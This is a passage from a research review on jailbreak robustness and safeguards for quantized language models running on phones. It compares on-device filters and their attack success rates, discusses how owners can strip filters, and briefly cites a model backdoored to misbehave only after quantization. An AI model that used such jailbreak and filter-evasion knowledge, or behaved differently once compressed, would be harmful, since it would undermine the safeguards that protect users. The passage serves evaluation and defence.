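A company that hosts a model can screen prompts and replies with separate classifiers, and rewrite a suspicious prompt to disrupt an attack (prompt repair). It can also suspend accounts that keep making harmful requests. Wang and colleagues point out that the company can trace calls to its servers, whereas misuse of an offline model leaves much less evidence. *MOMAT* (2026) likewise describes compressed models on phones and similar devices as lacking server-side filters and oversight. Downloaded weights also do not receive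 later repairs unless the user replaces them.

Wang and colleagues also tested four models on a phone, a OnePlus with 16 gigabytes of memory, about 6 of them free for the model. They installed 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2-0.5B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Dolly 3B, entered harmful requests by hand and got harmful answers. They conclude that the weaknesses come from the models and that server tests are a fair substitute for phone tests. The test shows that small models can fail on a real phone, but it produced no attack success rates, so it can't show that they fail equally often on a phone and on a server.

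Even less outside evidence exists for the closed models that come with a phone or computer. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), public evaluations of closed models have relied on the configuration that the vendor reports, and before that audit nobody outside the vendors had tested the reliability of the configuration that app developers get. Reliability here concerns confident mistakes rather than harmful compliance. But the same gap matters for refusals, because a vendor's safety results apply to a customer's device only if the vendor tested the same compressed copy with the same filters.

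### Safeguards small enough for a phone

Some outer safeguards can run on the device. Wang and colleagues added four of them to all 59 models in their survey and measured how much extra memory each safeguard needed.

| Safeguard | What it does | Extra memory | Effect on attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts that contain improbable strings of text | 563 MB | Almost zero for some machine-tuned suffixes, little change for naturally worded attacks |
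| Llama Guard 3-1B | Blocks prompts that a classifier labels harmful | 2,886 MB | About half for most attacks, but only 2% lower for the template with an adaptive search |
| Retokenization | Splits the words of a prompt in unusual places | 8 MB | About 20% on average for most attacks |
| Safety reminder | Adds instructions to answer responsibly | None | At most 16% lower |

Llama Guard 3-1B would take up nearly half the free memory on the phone that Wang and colleagues used, more than a 4-bit copy of a 3-billion-parameter chat model would. A developer could quantize Llama Guard too, but would then have to check that it still recognised harmful prompts.

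Retokenization kept the attack success rate low partly by making the models misread prompts. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave an irrelevant, harmless reply. The models would presumably misread some ordinary questions too, which makes the low rate less impressive.

Safety reminders worked mainly on models that were already fairly safe. A reminder can prompt a model to use its safety training, but it can't make up for a lack of that training. In the more robust families, reminders cut the attack success rate to between 54% and 86% of its original level. They did little for the weaker families, and the rate for MobileLLaMA rose slightly. Some models acknowledged the reminder and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

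A larger guard looks much more effective. When Yi and colleagues put Llama Guard 3-8B in front of four small models, the success rates of two jailbreaks fell from 20–80% to 0–2%. However, they used the same classifier to judge the replies, so some harmful content that it failed to block may also have gone uncounted. At 8 billion parameters, the guard is also larger than any of the models it protected, and far too large for most phones.

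LiteLMGuard, a small text classifier that decides whether the chat model should see a prompt, is a more practical design for a phone. It removed at least 87% of unsafe answers on average and added a delay of about 135 milliseconds. It also stopped every attempt with one role-play jailbreak, although its developers hadn't trained it on jailbreaks. The two test sets contained only harmful requests, so these results don't measure how often it would block a harmless question that sounds dangerous. On its developers' own mixture of suitable and unsuitable prompts, it classified 97.75% correctly.

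A filter on the device mostly protects ordinary users and the company whose app they use. Someone who controls the weights can run the model without the filter, so on-device safeguards offer much less protection against a determined owner than a hosted service does.

### Fragility and harm

A model can comply with harmful requests often and still be less dangerous than others, because its answers may be useless. Wang and colleagues measured how much of each harmful reply consisted of repeated three-word sequences. The share was above 40% for most of the weaker families and about 80% for Dolly, compared with less than 5% for two larger models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. When they asked TinyLlama how to injure someone, it repeated one generic phrase and gave no detail. But Llama 3.2, also a small model, gave fluent, varied answers when it failed to refuse.

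More capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%.

FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* combines willingness and skill in one measure:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

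Suppose a small model complies with 40% of dangerous chemistry requests and gets 40% of the answers right, while a large one complies with 20% and gets 70% right. Multiplying the two rates gives scores of 0.16 for the small model and 0.14 for the large one, so the small model is twice as fragile but hardly more dangerous. If someone removes the safeguards and both models comply with 90% of requests, the scores become 0.36 and 0.63.

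FAR.AI found this pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, where effective dangerous capability grew with size after the researchers removed the safeguards. The accuracy figures are only a rough guide to how much a model could help someone plan an attack, because they come from multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by guessing.

However, some harms require little skill. The compressed copies of Phi-2 and RedPajama wrote phishing emails, hateful posts and false news when Nakka and colleagues asked for them directly. An insulting message can hurt someone even if it is inaccurate. Low capability is therefore more reassuring for technical misuse, where a vague answer about a weapon gives an attacker little help, than for harassment, scams or conversations with vulnerable users.

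### Testing a model before release

Kaya and Kadadekar both conclude that each compressed copy of a model needs its own safety test, and Nakka and colleagues give vendors the same advice. For example, a company building a homework helper for phones with a 4-bit copy of a well-known 3-billion-parameter model could reasonably use the original's published safety results to choose the model, but they would be a poor basis for releasing the copy. Testing only the original would also miss deliberate tampering. Kaya cites earlier work in which attackers prepared a model that behaved well at full precision and misbehaved only after quantization.

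The company should test the app as its users will receive it, with the same compressed file, software, system message and filters. Testing the model without the filters as well would show how much the app depends on them. The tests should include direct requests and several types of jailbreak. If pupils will paste in documents or web pages, the tests should also include some that contain planted instructions.

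The company should also put harmless requests in the same disguises, to tell real refusals from misunderstanding. Ordinary questions that sound dangerous, such as a history question about explosives, would show whether the app refuses too much to be useful. People should read a sample of the replies, since automated judges can score nonsense as safe. The test should require full written answers. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that compressing Qwen3-1.7B affected its free-text answers more than its multiple-choice scores, so those scores could look fine even if the app's written answers have got worse.

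Sending the same prompts to the original and the compressed copy makes small changes easier to detect. In Kaya's test of Llama 3.2 3B on 400 jailbreaks, the two versions received different labels on 67 prompts. Only the original complied with 54 of these and only the compressed copy with 13, so the change was:

$$\frac{13-54}{400} = -10.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

The margin of error was about 4 points either way, but it would have been nearly 7 with a separate set of 400 prompts for each version. The company still shouldn't read much into a few changed answers. In another of Kaya's tests, even 8-bit copies changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same. An 8-bit copy is therefore a useful baseline for how much variation to expect.

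If the company has many compressed copies to choose from, it can first check whether their refusals still begin in the usual way. Kadadekar built a score from four features of how refusals begin. The score flagged all ten copies that had lost refusals without a clear loss of quality, and cleared 23 of the other 35. It was tuned on those same copies, so it would need recalibrating for other models and can't replace a full test.

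Nakka and colleagues also advise app developers to filter the model's output and block its access to passwords and keys. For example, the model in a homework helper shouldn't have access to a pupil's saved logins, however well it did in the tests.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the weights, the compression method, the software, the system message or a filter. Even a new conversion tool can affect the model's behaviour. Kaya made two copies of Qwen2.5-3B with about 5 bits per weight. The copy made with llama.cpp behaved like the original, while the copy made with another program produced more harmful continuations. The company should also retest when new jailbreaks appear, even if nothing in the app has changed.
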